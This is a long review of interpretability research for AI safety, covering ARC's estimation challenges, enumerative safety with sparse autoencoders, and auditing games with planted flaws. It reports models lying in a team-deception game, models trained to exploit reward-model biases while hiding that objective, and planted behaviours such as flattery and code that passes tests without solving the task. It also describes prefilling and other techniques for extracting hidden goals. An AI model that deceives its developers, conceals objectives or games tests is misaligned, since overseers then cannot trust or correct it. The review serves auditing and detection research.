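```
error rate ≈ (2 × 1/4,096) / 2π ≈ 1/13,000
```

ARC draws the inputs from a normal distribution that is the same in every direction, so the share of the circle equals the share of inputs. The result is very close to the measured error rate and took only a handful of operations to compute. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs for similar precision.

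ARC's surprise tally for this explanation is:

| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all 10 parameters, and whether each of 4 weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which constant is larger in each of four regions | 4 |
| That the constants agree to 1 part in 2¹¹ in each of two regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

Almost no surprise remains after these checks, because the calculation is practically exact. ARC says that 40 bits "plausibly matches" the optimization that selected the model, since training probably had to make the constants nearly equal, but it did not measure that optimization separately. The firm upper limit on that optimization is the number of bits in the weights, which would be 320 at 32 bits per parameter. The number of bits of surprise also depends on which outcomes count as equally likely beforehand. So even on a model this small, the comparison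 with sampling gives a much more definite pass mark than surprise accounting.

### From 32 parameters to 432

The 32-parameter model finds the second largest of three numbers with 98.5 percent accuracy. It already has too many regions for ARC to accept a purely case-by-case explanation. ARC found approximate symmetries that let one calculation stand in for several, and used them to produce two estimates with different amounts of compute. Both estimates were roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this model, though it is less sure than for the smaller one. The analysis also let ARC build a version by hand that is right 99.99 percent of the time.

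Checking regions one by one fails on larger models because the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth. The 432-parameter model has 16 neurons and takes ten numbers as input, so a run has 160 neuron states, each on or off. That allows up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, although many can't occur. At 32 bits per parameter, the weights hold 13,824 bits, so an explanation that used even 1 bit for each of 14,000 regions would need more bits than training could have stored in the weights. It would also take more compute than sampling.

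ARC instead looked for features, as in ordinary mechanistic interpretability. Neuron 2 approximately stores the maximum up to the previous step (or zero, if no number was positive), and neuron 4 stores how far the newest number exceeds that maximum. After the model reads 3 and then 9, neuron 2 holds about 3 and neuron 4 about 6. If the next number is 7, neuron 2 rises to 9 and neuron 4 falls to 0.

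Three more neurons help compute the maximum with one particular number left out. This helps with the task because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. ARC extended this idea to build a model by hand that has 22 neurons and is 99 percent accurate.

ARC understood part of the network, but not enough to produce an adequate estimate of the 95.3 percent. Most of the other 11 neurons have denser connections, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to those in its hand-built model. It also did not track the errors in its approximations, which grow as the neurons get more complex. ARC therefore published the model with a challenge to match random sampling on it, and said it would consider success on most of the larger AlgZoo models a major research breakthrough.

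### Attempts since January 2026

Two readers posted partial analyses in the comments on *AlgZoo*. One gave a formula for the activations of four neurons, based on the largest number so far, the second largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. The formula explained 99.2 percent of the variation, but this reader could only partly explain how the weights produce the pattern and had not examined the remaining neurons in detail.

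Martin Keane found that the hidden state moves along a spiral over time, so that its angle encodes a number's position. A smaller correction depends on whether the largest number came before or after the second largest. When asked for a mechanistic estimate of accuracy, Keane derived which neurons are on at each step and reduced the network to a linear calculation for each pair of positions, using only the two largest numbers. Keane had already found that the model is 100 percent accurate when every other number is set to zero, so an account of that case does not explain the 4.7 percent of errors.

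The challenge was still open when Paul Christiano returned to lead ARC later in 2026. He wrote in the comments on *Returning to ARC* (2026) that explaining the AlgZoo models "would be a huge milestone for us" and that he did not think any other mechanistic interpretability approach could handle them either.

A commenter then claimed to have calculated the 432-parameter model's accuracy from its weights, using private code. The calculated and sampled figures are both 0.953019. This exact match is a reason for doubt, because even a million random lists would leave a typical sampling error of about 0.0002. Agreement to six digits would normally take tens of billions of lists, unless both figures came from the same sample. In that case, the method may only sort observed errors into types. The challenge also requires a figure for compute, which the commenter did not give.

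ARC's own progress has been on a different problem. Its May 2026 paper, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, describes a method that beats sampling on networks with random weights. The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and approximates the averages, variances and higher-order correlations layer by layer, without running the network. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched sampling's error using less than a hundredth of the compute.

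However, the method relies on the weights being random. Training can make specific higher-order correlations important, and these would have to be specified for the method to track them. ARC compares the result to part of the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be handling trained networks, which ARC expects to be much harder. ARC had also said in 2025 that recurrent networks, the type in the 432-parameter challenge, would be much harder than these networks even with random weights, because recurrent networks reuse the same weights at every step.

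A public contest suggests that random networks are not a solved problem either. ARC and AIcrowd invited entrants to predict the average activations of random networks within a fixed compute budget. In the first main phase, the networks had 32 layers of 256 neurons. Jamesrahenry's *predicting a network without running* reports that the best published methods in that phase still depended on well-chosen samples. One team replaced every approximation in the standard formula method with the true value and found that even this version would have placed about fifth. The second phase used networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. Measurements by jamesrahenry suggest that formulas have the advantage over sampling for networks of that shape.

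### From small models to large ones

ARC argues that fully understanding these models is "practically a prerequisite" for ambitious interpretability of language models, because language models can easily do the same tasks. A complete account of a language model would have to include how it finds the second-largest number in a list. This is a strong argument against expecting a near-complete account of a large model soon. But the large model may use a different mechanism from the small one, and that mechanism could be easier or harder to explain.

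The small model may be harder to interpret because it is small. ARC's clean algorithm needs 22 neurons, so the trained model, which has 16, can't contain it in that form, though a larger network could. Anthropic's tiny digit classifiers were also harder to interpret than language models, and Cammarata's work at Goodfire suggests that large modern networks may be fairly legible. Some small networks have no clean rule to find. *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* (2023) explained how a small transformer labeled its inputs but argued that the model had never learned the function its designer trained it on, which made that function intractable to recover.

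This objection helps researchers who look for readable features more than it helps ARC. For ARC, an explanation can be as long and incomprehensible as the network itself, provided that an algorithm can use it to make good estimates. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) conjectures that a mechanistic method with access to the training history can match any estimation procedure. That would apply to messy networks too, so a long run of failures on AlgZoo would count against ARC's program even if large models turned out to be legible.

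Safety work may also not need full understanding, since an auditor may have to find only one flaw, though certification would require more. ARC itself says that partial success at estimating low probabilities could be useful. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, describes an early test of methods for estimating how often language models with one to four layers would choose a particular rare token. Partial understanding helped, since the best method that used the model's internals beat plain sampling, but simpler methods that searched for inputs likely to produce the token did better.

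Christiano gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes human researchers obsolete. He thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. ARC is prepared to give up on any method that scales worse than training. Another ARC researcher writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem that involves identifying a model's structure and using it in an estimate. The researcher would consider continued failure on toy examples "a huge red flag".

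## Enumerative safety: listing every feature and checking for danger

ARC hopes to certify a model by estimating how often it will fail. Anthropic's researchers had proposed a different approach in 2022, listing all of a model's features and checking that none is dangerous. This is usually called enumerative safety.

The idea comes from *Toy Models of Superposition*, an Anthropic paper mostly about very small networks. One section explains why superposition matters for safety. Nobody knew how to show that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate people. The researchers thought that going through every feature would help, because it would allow claims that begin "for every feature in this model". It might also turn up problems nobody had thought to look for. A year later, Olah made the idea the "north star" of *Interpretability Dreams*. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable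 Features in Language Models* (2023), an early SAE paper, calls it "an ambitious dream" and describes the hoped-for result as a guarantee against dangerous behaviors such as deception.

The simplest argument is that a model can't deliberately deceive anyone without a feature for deception, so if the complete list has no such feature, the model is safe in that respect. The 2022 paper says in a footnote that this isn't quite the right claim. A model that knows about the world has to represent deception, for example to follow the plot of a crime novel. The footnote suggests a subtler claim, that the deception features play no part in certain circuits. For example, they might be active when the model summarizes a fraud trial but not influence what it tells users about its own work. Showing this would require a list of the relevant circuits as well as the features.

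Either version needs four things to be true:

1. The dictionary contains every feature that matters.
2. Each feature's label is correct.
3. Any dangerous behavior involves at least one feature that a reviewer would recognize as dangerous.
4. The list remains valid on new inputs and after further training.

### Rare concepts need larger dictionaries

Most of the evidence concerns completeness. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million units on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. To check whether an SAE had a feature for a concept, they gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five most active features at the last token. Claude described what each feature responds to, and a person judged whether any description was specifically about the concept. The model could name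 every London borough, but even the largest SAE had features for only about 60 percent of them.

Whether a concept had its own feature depended mainly on how often the concept appeared in the training text. The researchers tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables). In every category, the larger dictionaries had features for rarer concepts. A dictionary was more likely than not to have a feature for a concept if the concept's frequency was above roughly 1 divided by the number of live units in the dictionary.

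A live unit is one that activated at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 65 percent of the units in the largest dictionary never activated, which left around 12 million live units. The often-quoted figure of more than 30 million features therefore includes some 22 million units that were inactive on that sample, although a unit for a very rare concept could also be inactive in a sample of that size. With 12 million live units, the threshold is about one mention in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs about a billion live units, or 83 times as many.

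Training compute is proportional to the number of units multiplied by the number of training steps. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples to learn each concept, then 83 times as many units also require 83 times as much training data, and compute for a single layer grows by 83 × 83, or nearly 7,000 times. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably "orders of magnitude short" of all the features, and that finding them all in every layer would take much more compute than training Claude itself. They called this untenable without far more efficient algorithms.

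Google DeepMind also observed that larger SAEs capture concepts that smaller ones had left in their reconstruction error. These results are strong evidence that the dictionaries were incomplete, but neither gives the total number of features. Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of that number and did not know how they would recognize a complete list.

One could try to estimate the total number of features as ecologists estimate an animal population, by taking two samples and counting how many animals are in both. The two SAEs for Llama 3 8B that shared 30 percent of their roughly 131,000 features would imply a total of 131,000/0.3, or about 437,000. But this assumes that all features are equally easy to find. *Position* (2025), a paper on the consistency of SAE features, shows in experiments on artificial data that SAEs relearn common features more reliably than rare ones. This increases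 the overlap between the samples, which tends to make the estimate too low. If many of the unshared units were artifacts of training, that would push it up.

Coverage scores need a control, too. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matched SAE units to attributes that people had labeled in images. The score of an untrained SAE rose steadily as its dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 units, because more units produce more chance matches. Rare attributes matched badly, and none of the four images the researchers retrieved for "purple underparts" showed the attribute. A lab that reports rising coverage should therefore also report the score of an untrained dictionary of the same size.

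A larger dictionary may not help when two features always occur together in the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that reconstruction alone can't reliably separate them. If every training text about an AI lying to its developers were also science fiction, an SAE might learn a single unit for both, and a reviewer would reasonably label it "science fiction".

### Labels that missed the lies

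*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether features labeled as deception are active when a model lies. The researchers adapted a party game in which the model secretly leads one team and the other players ask which side it is on. The model will probably lose if it answers truthfully. All 38 models tested lied at least once.

The researchers then examined some of these lies with the Gemma Scope SAEs. Features with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" were inactive during most of the lies. Of the features they expected to see, only one, for secrecy in interactions, was reliably active. In Llama 3.3 70B, they adjusted more than 100 features related to deception, but the model kept lying about its team, even though the same tool could stop it from mentioning bananas.

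An auditor who relied on those labels would have found the deception features, seen that they were inactive, and cleared a model that was lying. The evidence is preliminary, with 2 to 30 trials per model. A model that bluffs in a game may also represent the bluff as playing a role, which is different from misleading its developers. Templeton and colleagues found that changing the deception features in Claude 3 Sonnet did affect its output. So the game results show that some automatic labels are unreliable, but not whether other features track lying.

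A second experiment by DeLeeuw and colleagues hints that SAE activations might contain the information even without the labels. They gave Llama a set of 149 prompts that offered it a chance to trade on inside information. The overall pattern of SAE activations separated the answers in which it made the trade from its refusals. However, the units that differed most included ones for financial transactions and quantity fields in structured data, so the pattern may reflect the wording of the prompts and have little to do with dishonesty.

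Labels can also be wrong because they usually describe only the strongest activations. According to *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, most activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature are unrelated to the bridge. This does little harm if the weak activations are noise. But a feature that responds strongly to stage magic might also respond weakly whenever the model misleads a user, and a reviewer who read only its top examples would judge it harmless.

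### Harmless features in dangerous combinations

Even a complete list with perfect labels might not contain an entry for the danger, because features can represent a concept in combination. Templeton and colleagues note that a dictionary without a New York City feature can still represent the city by activating "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together. This makes their coverage figures less worrying, since the dictionary may still contain the model's information about a borough that has no feature of its own. But it also makes the reviewer's job harder. An honest assistant needs features for false statements and for what a user can check, and a model could use the same two features together to choose a lie that the user won't discover.

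*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a critical essay from 2023, considers the most important objection to enumerative safety to be that features are hard to judge as dangerous one at a time. A feature that responds to guns may mean only that the model can recognize a gun, and the danger of a combination of features is hard to predict from each feature alone, just as the danger of a molecule is hard to predict from its atoms. The essay also points out that dangerous properties tend to be broad abilities. A model's awareness of its own situation, for example, would include information about the date, its location and what its users need, and removing this information would make the model less useful. In some cases the danger may come from outside the network, because a model that follows written instructions can do harm by following a harmful document.

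Checking every combination of features directly is infeasible, because 12 million live features form about 72 trillion pairs, even without counting larger groups. The circuit version of the claim is a better answer because it covers how features affect one another and ignores pairs that never interact. But it depends on tracing circuits reliably, and Anthropic's attribution graphs gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts its researchers tried.

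### New inputs and further training

The 2022 paper says that a safety guarantee requires an account of the model that holds on inputs unlike those in the researchers' data. Templeton and colleagues found two encouraging signs. Their SAEs were trained only on text, yet many features also responded to pictures of the same things. A feature for security vulnerabilities responded both to general discussion of them and to actual vulnerable code, so features learned from text that discusses a danger might also respond to a real instance of it. The researchers called these observations very preliminary, and the SAEs' training data included no conversations in the format Claude uses with its users.

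Other inputs have produced poor results, including the disguised request for password-stealing software, which left Anthropic's attribution graph full of errors. A monitor built on SAE features can also fail without warning, because an inactive feature looks the same whether the danger is absent or the feature has missed it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes this as a risk for any safety tool that relies on such features.

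A more basic difficulty is that an SAE can learn only from activations that occur. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger argues that a deceptive model may not think about deception until it has an opportunity to deceive, just as a factory cleaning robot may have no plan for what to do in a jungle. Until then, it might cooperate because cooperating works well under supervision. If the thoughts that would reveal the deception arise only in a situation the developers never created, they won't be in the recorded activations, and a dictionary of any size could miss them.

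Further training can create new features or change how the model uses old ones, so a list made for one version can't show that the next is safe. Barez and colleagues give the example of a deception circuit that is reported as removed even though a backup pathway has emerged since the removal. Templeton and colleagues left open whether features could show that fine-tuning had made bad behavior more likely. Shone and Dunlap's later work on comparing neurons suggests that features sometimes can, but finding some changes is much easier than showing that there are no others.

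### The chance of catching everything

A simple calculation shows how demanding the first two conditions are. Let c be the share of dangerous features that the dictionary contains, m the share of those that reviewers mistake for harmless, and k the number of dangerous features in the model. The chance of catching any one of them is c(1 − m), so

```
chance of catching all k = (c(1 − m))^k
```

With c = 0.8, m = 0.05 and k = 5, the chance of catching all five is 0.76⁵, or about 25 percent. The chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.24⁵, or 99.9 percent.

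| Coverage (c) | Missed in review (m) | All five caught | At least one caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.0008% | 39% |
| 80% | 5% | 25% | 99.9% |
| 95% | 5% | 60% | over 99.9% |
| 100% | 5% | 77% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1% | 90% | over 99.9% |

Even with a complete dictionary, reviewers who miss 5 percent of dangerous features would overlook at least one of the five almost a quarter of the time. Training larger SAEs can't fix this. But an investigator using the same imperfect list is very likely to find at least one of several dangerous features, which is enough for an audit with a single planted flaw.

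The formula assumes that reviewers catch or miss each feature independently. In practice, the misses would probably be related, because rare features tend to be missing together and a reviewer who fails to recognize one kind of deception will probably fail on similar features. Related misses make catching all five features more likely, and catching at least one less likely, than the table shows. In the extreme case, where reviewers catch either all five or none, both chances are 76 percent.

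The value of c matters more than this assumption. Eighty percent is a generous value for c, since Anthropic's largest dictionary covered only about 60 percent of London boroughs, and an unusual kind of deception might appear much less often in the training text than a borough does. Nobody knows c or k for a real model, so the formula can't produce an actual probability of safety.

### Cheaper review and narrower claims

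Reviewing every feature would also take a lot of labor. At one minute per feature, 12 million features would take 200,000 hours, or about 100 person-years. A billion would take more than 8,000 person-years. If reviewers wrongly flagged 1 percent of the 12 million, they would then have 120,000 harmless features to investigate.

AI models could label the features, as they already do for researchers. Olah accepts that this may prove necessary but worries about relying on AI to check the safety of AI. The labeling model might be untrustworthy, and workarounds could leave interpretability with the same blind spots as other safety methods. He would prefer to use the structure among the features. Many seem to form families, such as neurons for a particular word in a particular language, so a reviewer could examine a whole family at once, much as one can understand a large database without reading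 every entry. This would save a lot of work, but the reviewer could miss a dangerous feature in an otherwise ordinary family.

Another reply is that researchers don't have to explain everything if they can limit how much harm the unexplained part could do. Google DeepMind's team thinks networks have some legible structure and a long tail of messy rules of thumb, and it is comfortable with strategies that ignore the tail or limit its effects. Barez and colleagues suggest looking for a mathematical upper limit on how far a model's computation can differ from a more readable stand-in's, given how well the stand-in reconstructs it. Such a limit would be valuable but is still only a proposal. To be useful, it would have to cover the worst case, which average reconstruction error doesn't measure.

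Until such a limit exists, Barez and colleagues want researchers to report how much of the model they examined. Researchers should write that they found no deception circuit among the components with the top 10 percent of attribution scores, rather than that none exists. This is more honest, but those components could contain far more or far less than 10 percent of the danger.

A laboratory can also search for one named danger instead of trying to list every feature. Nanda has called detecting deception a much lower bar than fully auditing a model. But DeepMind's team found that, for a known target, researchers do better by building a dataset of examples than by searching an SAE's dictionary. The team still considers SAEs powerful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, which is the part of the original case for enumeration that still holds when the list is incomplete.

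### Whether laboratories still pursue it

No major laboratory appears to state enumerative safety as a goal in 2026. None of the goals in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, as updated on October 19, involves listing a model's features. On its interpretability team's page, Anthropic describes mapping internal mechanisms as its early work and says it now increasingly uses its methods to find problems in real models. Google DeepMind's team reported in December 2025 that it had turned away from complete reverse-engineering over the previous year.

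In a 2025 essay, Amodei hopes for an MRI that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model". This is the closest later statement to enumerative safety from a laboratory's leadership, though Amodei doesn't say that it requires a list of features. Barez and colleagues still count complete mechanistic understanding among six current research directions. The most concrete target in that direction is Gao's fully interpretable model with the abilities of GPT-1. Building it would test whether a complete account is possible, using a model too weak to be dangerous.

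## Auditing games with planted flaws

Researchers can use an auditing game to test whether their methods can catch a dangerous feature, even without a complete list of the model's features. A red team trains a hidden objective or habit into the model, and a blue team investigates it without knowing what the flaw is. A judge then compares the blue team's answer with the flaw the red team planted.

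Because the researchers know the flaw, they can calculate how often auditors catch it. This catch rate determines how reassuring an unsuccessful search is. Suppose a developer thinks a new model has a 10 percent chance of having a hidden objective. Its auditors would find such an objective 80 percent of the time, and they never raise false alarms. If they find nothing, the chance falls to

```
(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2 percent
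```

With a catch rate of 13 percent, it would fall only to about 9 percent.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes an auditing game as a test of whether researchers can understand what is happening inside a model. Nobody can calculate the result of such a test from reconstruction error. The game allows any method, so if a blue team wins just by talking to the model, that result becomes the baseline for methods that look inside it.

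### Anthropic's 2025 game

Samuel Marks and other researchers at Anthropic described the best-known game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku the hidden objective of getting high scores from its reward model, a separate model that rates answers during training in place of people.

According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the researchers planted the objective in two stages. First they trained the model on invented documents about a fictitious University of Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, some harmless (including chocolate in recipes) and some harmful (not advising people to see a doctor). Then they trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. The project took several months, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced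 Claude to become deceptive*.

Leaving out five preferences let researchers check whether the model had learned a general objective or just 47 habits. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) made a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B. Their model also acted on preferences it had only read about, which suggests that it had learned a general objective.

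Four teams investigated Anthropic's model. Three had its weights and samples of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and failed despite extensive efforts. Marks told VentureBeat that human teams spend a few days on audits like these.

One successful technique was to have the model write the user's next message, which didn't require looking inside it. Anthropic had trained the model to hide its planted preferences when writing as the assistant, but not when writing as the simulated user. The user messages revealed information about those preferences in 1.2 percent of samples, and having the model continue a third-person text about the assistant did so in 11.4 percent. Even the lower rate is useful when investigators can take many samples, since 100 samples have about a 70 percent chance of including at least one revealing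 message.

Researchers also used SAEs to find features that were active when the model was pursuing its objective, even on innocent requests. But they had trained these SAEs on data that included the invented documents, so the SAEs could have learned a feature for the secret that an SAE trained on ordinary text might lack.

### What four teams can establish

The result is weak statistical evidence that access to weights and training data helps. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was going to fail, there would be a one in four chance that it was the team without access. The three teams with access all succeeded, but the exact 95 percent confidence interval for their true success rate runs from 29 to 100 percent.

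Every successful team had both the weights and the training data, so more teams would not have shown how much each contributed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, attributes the successes largely to the training data. Google DeepMind's interpretability team adds that a small fraction of the data consisted of obviously suspicious documents, so some solutions amounted to "a fancy semantic search", or searching the text by meaning. The team still considers the game great work but is very unsure that such solutions would work on a real hidden objective.

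### Automated auditors

Human blue teams can't repeat a game once they know the answer, and recruiting enough expert auditors for good statistics is nearly impossible. AI agents can start the same investigation from scratch as often as researchers like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes an agent that talks to the model, searches its training data and uses interpretability tools. The agent won the 2025 game in 13 percent of runs under realistic conditions.

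The agent often fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many copies in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate from 13 to 42 percent. But four independent runs at the original rate would include at least one success about 43 percent of the time, so the increase may reflect more effort rather than better tools. Anthropic also developed and tested the agent on the same game, which may have inflated both rates.

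Anthropic reported that interpretability tools and data search were both key to winning. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents in that work succeeded with an SAE trained on the invented documents and failed with one trained without them. They worry that the SAE may have been a complicated way of searching the data for incriminating text. In a real model, the documents behind a flaw might be extremely rare, or the flaw might come from many documents that each look harmless.

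The Llama replication provides some evidence that SAEs can do more than this. Sheshadri and colleagues used an off-the-shelf SAE that had not been trained on the invented documents. One of its features was active when the model added a needless movie recommendation, gave a country's population in parentheses or acted on other planted preferences. But the researchers already knew what to look for. In the original Llama model, the same feature was active mainly on chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor who relied on a label from that model could easily have ignored it.

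### Fifty-six planted flaws

A result on one hidden objective may not hold for others. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore planted 14 behaviors in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests and opposition to AI regulation. They trained four models for each behavior, 56 in total. Two of the four learned the behavior from sample conversations and two from documents describing it, and in each pair one model was trained more strongly against confessing.

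The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. In each run, it investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The three best additions were all black-box tools, which use only a model's inputs and outputs:

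| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Having the model continue raw text, without the chat format | 58.0% |
| Having it write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of its answer (prefilling) | 51.6% |

An auditor using prefilling might start the model's answer with "My secret plan is" and let it finish the sentence. The success rates in the table are for scaffolded versions, in which a second model writes many varied inputs and collects the answers. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, none of these methods did better than ordinary chat. The agent often prefilled words that the model would probably have said anyway, and it never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

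Internal tools helped less. On models trained from documents with the weaker training against confession, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by nearly 4 percentage points. SAEs helped little on any type of model. Steering models toward honesty reduced overall success to 22.3 percent, partly because the steered models confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent pursued those false confessions.

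The agent caused some of these failures. One model wrote code that passed specific tests without solving the problem. The SAE showed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent responded with generic coding questions and missed the behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. Their scores therefore measure a tool and an auditor together, and a more capable auditor might find more with the same SAE.

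### Turning an activation into text and back

An agent can read a sentence more easily than a list of feature activations. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is meant to provide such sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with two copies of the model they want to study. The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of one of its input tokens and writes a description z. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces a rebuilt activation ĥ:

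```
h → verbalizer → z → reconstructor → ĥ
```

The score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 1 minus the FVU.

At first the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation as input. The researchers therefore have Claude Opus 4.5 read short pieces of text and guess what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each. They train the verbalizer to produce these guesses from the corresponding activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the guesses. This gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

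In the main stage of training, the verbalizer writes descriptions of each activation and gets a higher reward when the reconstructor's error is smaller. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to rebuild activations from the new descriptions. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from its earlier way of writing. The FVE rises to between 0.6 and 0.8, which is no higher than for the SAEs discussed earlier, although the models and layers differ too much for a close comparison.

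Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the two models had developed a private code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. These changes lowered the FVE only slightly, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

They also tested whether the descriptions correspond to anything the model uses. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", they edited the description to refer to a mouse. They then rebuilt one activation from the original description and one from the edited version, and steered the model along the difference between the two. The model switched to a mouse-related rhyme about half the time.

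The descriptions also contain many false statements, such as quotations that don't appear in the text. False details are usually related to the real subject, and claims that recur over several tokens are more likely to be true. An auditor can check claims about the text by reading it, but not claims about what the model is thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues didn't measure how often claims about the model's thinking are false.

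### NLAs in the auditing game

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then gave the model from the 2025 game to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To win, the agent had to find that the model had learned that its odd behavior exploited the known biases of reward models. Noticing an odd behavior, such as adding chocolate to recipes, was not enough. The researchers trained the NLA and a comparison SAE only on generic text, without the invented documents.

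Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an agent with no access to the training data won 12 to 15 percent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 percent without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to show one of its habits, applied the NLA to the answer and found descriptions that mentioned reward model biases. This result is better for interpretability than the original game's, because the agent couldn't have won by searching the data.

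NLAs also raised the success rate when agents had the full training data, while SAEs did not reliably help in any condition. But when agents had only the first-stage data, which included the invented documents, search alone worked well and NLAs added nothing. The agents often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. This supports DeepMind's caveat about the original game.

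The 12 to 15 percent warrants caution because the researchers trained the NLA at a layer where earlier work had already located a feature for reward model bias. NLAs trained at a later layer often mentioned specific preferences but never the reward model. An auditor facing an unknown flaw wouldn't know which layer to choose.

The verbalizer was also a copy of the flawed model, so its weights already contained information from the Oxford documents. It might have inferred the explanation from that knowledge instead of reading it from the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer could add inferences. This possibility doesn't matter much to an auditor who can confirm the explanation independently, but it weakens the evidence that the activation itself contained the explanation.

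They also changed the scoring rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, because the earlier rules had undervalued it. Two researchers scored 22 reports by hand to calibrate the new rules. The change is reasonable, but it favors a tool that produces sentences about reward model bias.

### Better reconstruction, worse audits

Further training doesn't necessarily make an NLA more useful for auditing. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and tested them on tasks that resemble parts of an audit. One task tested whether an NLA's descriptions revealed when a passage was written, which Qwen could not reliably identify from reading the passage. All the scores improved over the first 100 training steps. Over the next 400, reconstruction kept improving, but scores fell for dating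 passages and for revealing how Qwen did mathematics.

Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer may make room for details that help the reconstructor by dropping information that helps an auditor. So reconstruction error can mislead researchers about NLAs as well as SAEs. Changes such as using activations from several layers improved most of the audit scores, but the researchers could only find this out by measuring those scores directly.

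A description can also be specific enough to identify an activation without revealing much about it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar, independently developed method whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time. Simple linear probes were still better at classifying the same activations.

Another objection is that a verbalizer may only rephrase the text around the activation. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests NLAs on models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word but never say it. The NLAs had been trained only on the original models, yet their descriptions included the word at 14 to 27 percent of positions. The NLAs couldn't have copied the word from the models' answers, but they might have inferred it from the hints, as a careful reader could.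 A fair test would therefore also ask such a reader to guess the word from the transcript.

### Measuring uplift

Uplift is the difference that access to a model's internals makes to an auditor's success, compared with black-box tools and at equal effort:

```
uplift = success rate with internal access − success rate with black-box tools
```

The result depends heavily on which black-box tools an auditor has. One of the AuditBench models learned from documents to oppose AI regulation and received the weaker training against confession. The agent found this behavior in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 of 16 with an SAE, and 15 of 16 with scaffolded prefilling. It succeeded in 14 of 16 with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations. The SAE's success rate was therefore 44 percentage points higher than chat's but 44 points lower than prefilling's.

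With only 16 runs per tool, chance could account for part of these differences. A standard method for comparing two proportions gives these 95 percent confidence intervals:

| Internal tool | Black-box comparison | Uplift (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | Chat alone | +44 | +13 to +66 |
| SAE | Scaffolded prefilling | −44 | −66 to −13 |
| Activation oracle | Scaffolded prefilling | −6 | −30 to +18 |

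The first row is good evidence that the SAE helped compared with chat alone, and the second is good evidence that prefilling was a better choice. The interval in the third row includes zero, so the data don't show whether the activation oracle or prefilling is better.

These intervals cover only chance variation between runs on one model. Sheshadri and colleagues presented this model as a case where SAEs made a difference, and it was also one of 12 they had used to develop their tools. Both facts make the first row look better than a typical result. The number of behaviors tested matters more than the number of runs for a claim about hidden behaviors in general, and AuditBench has only 14 behaviors.

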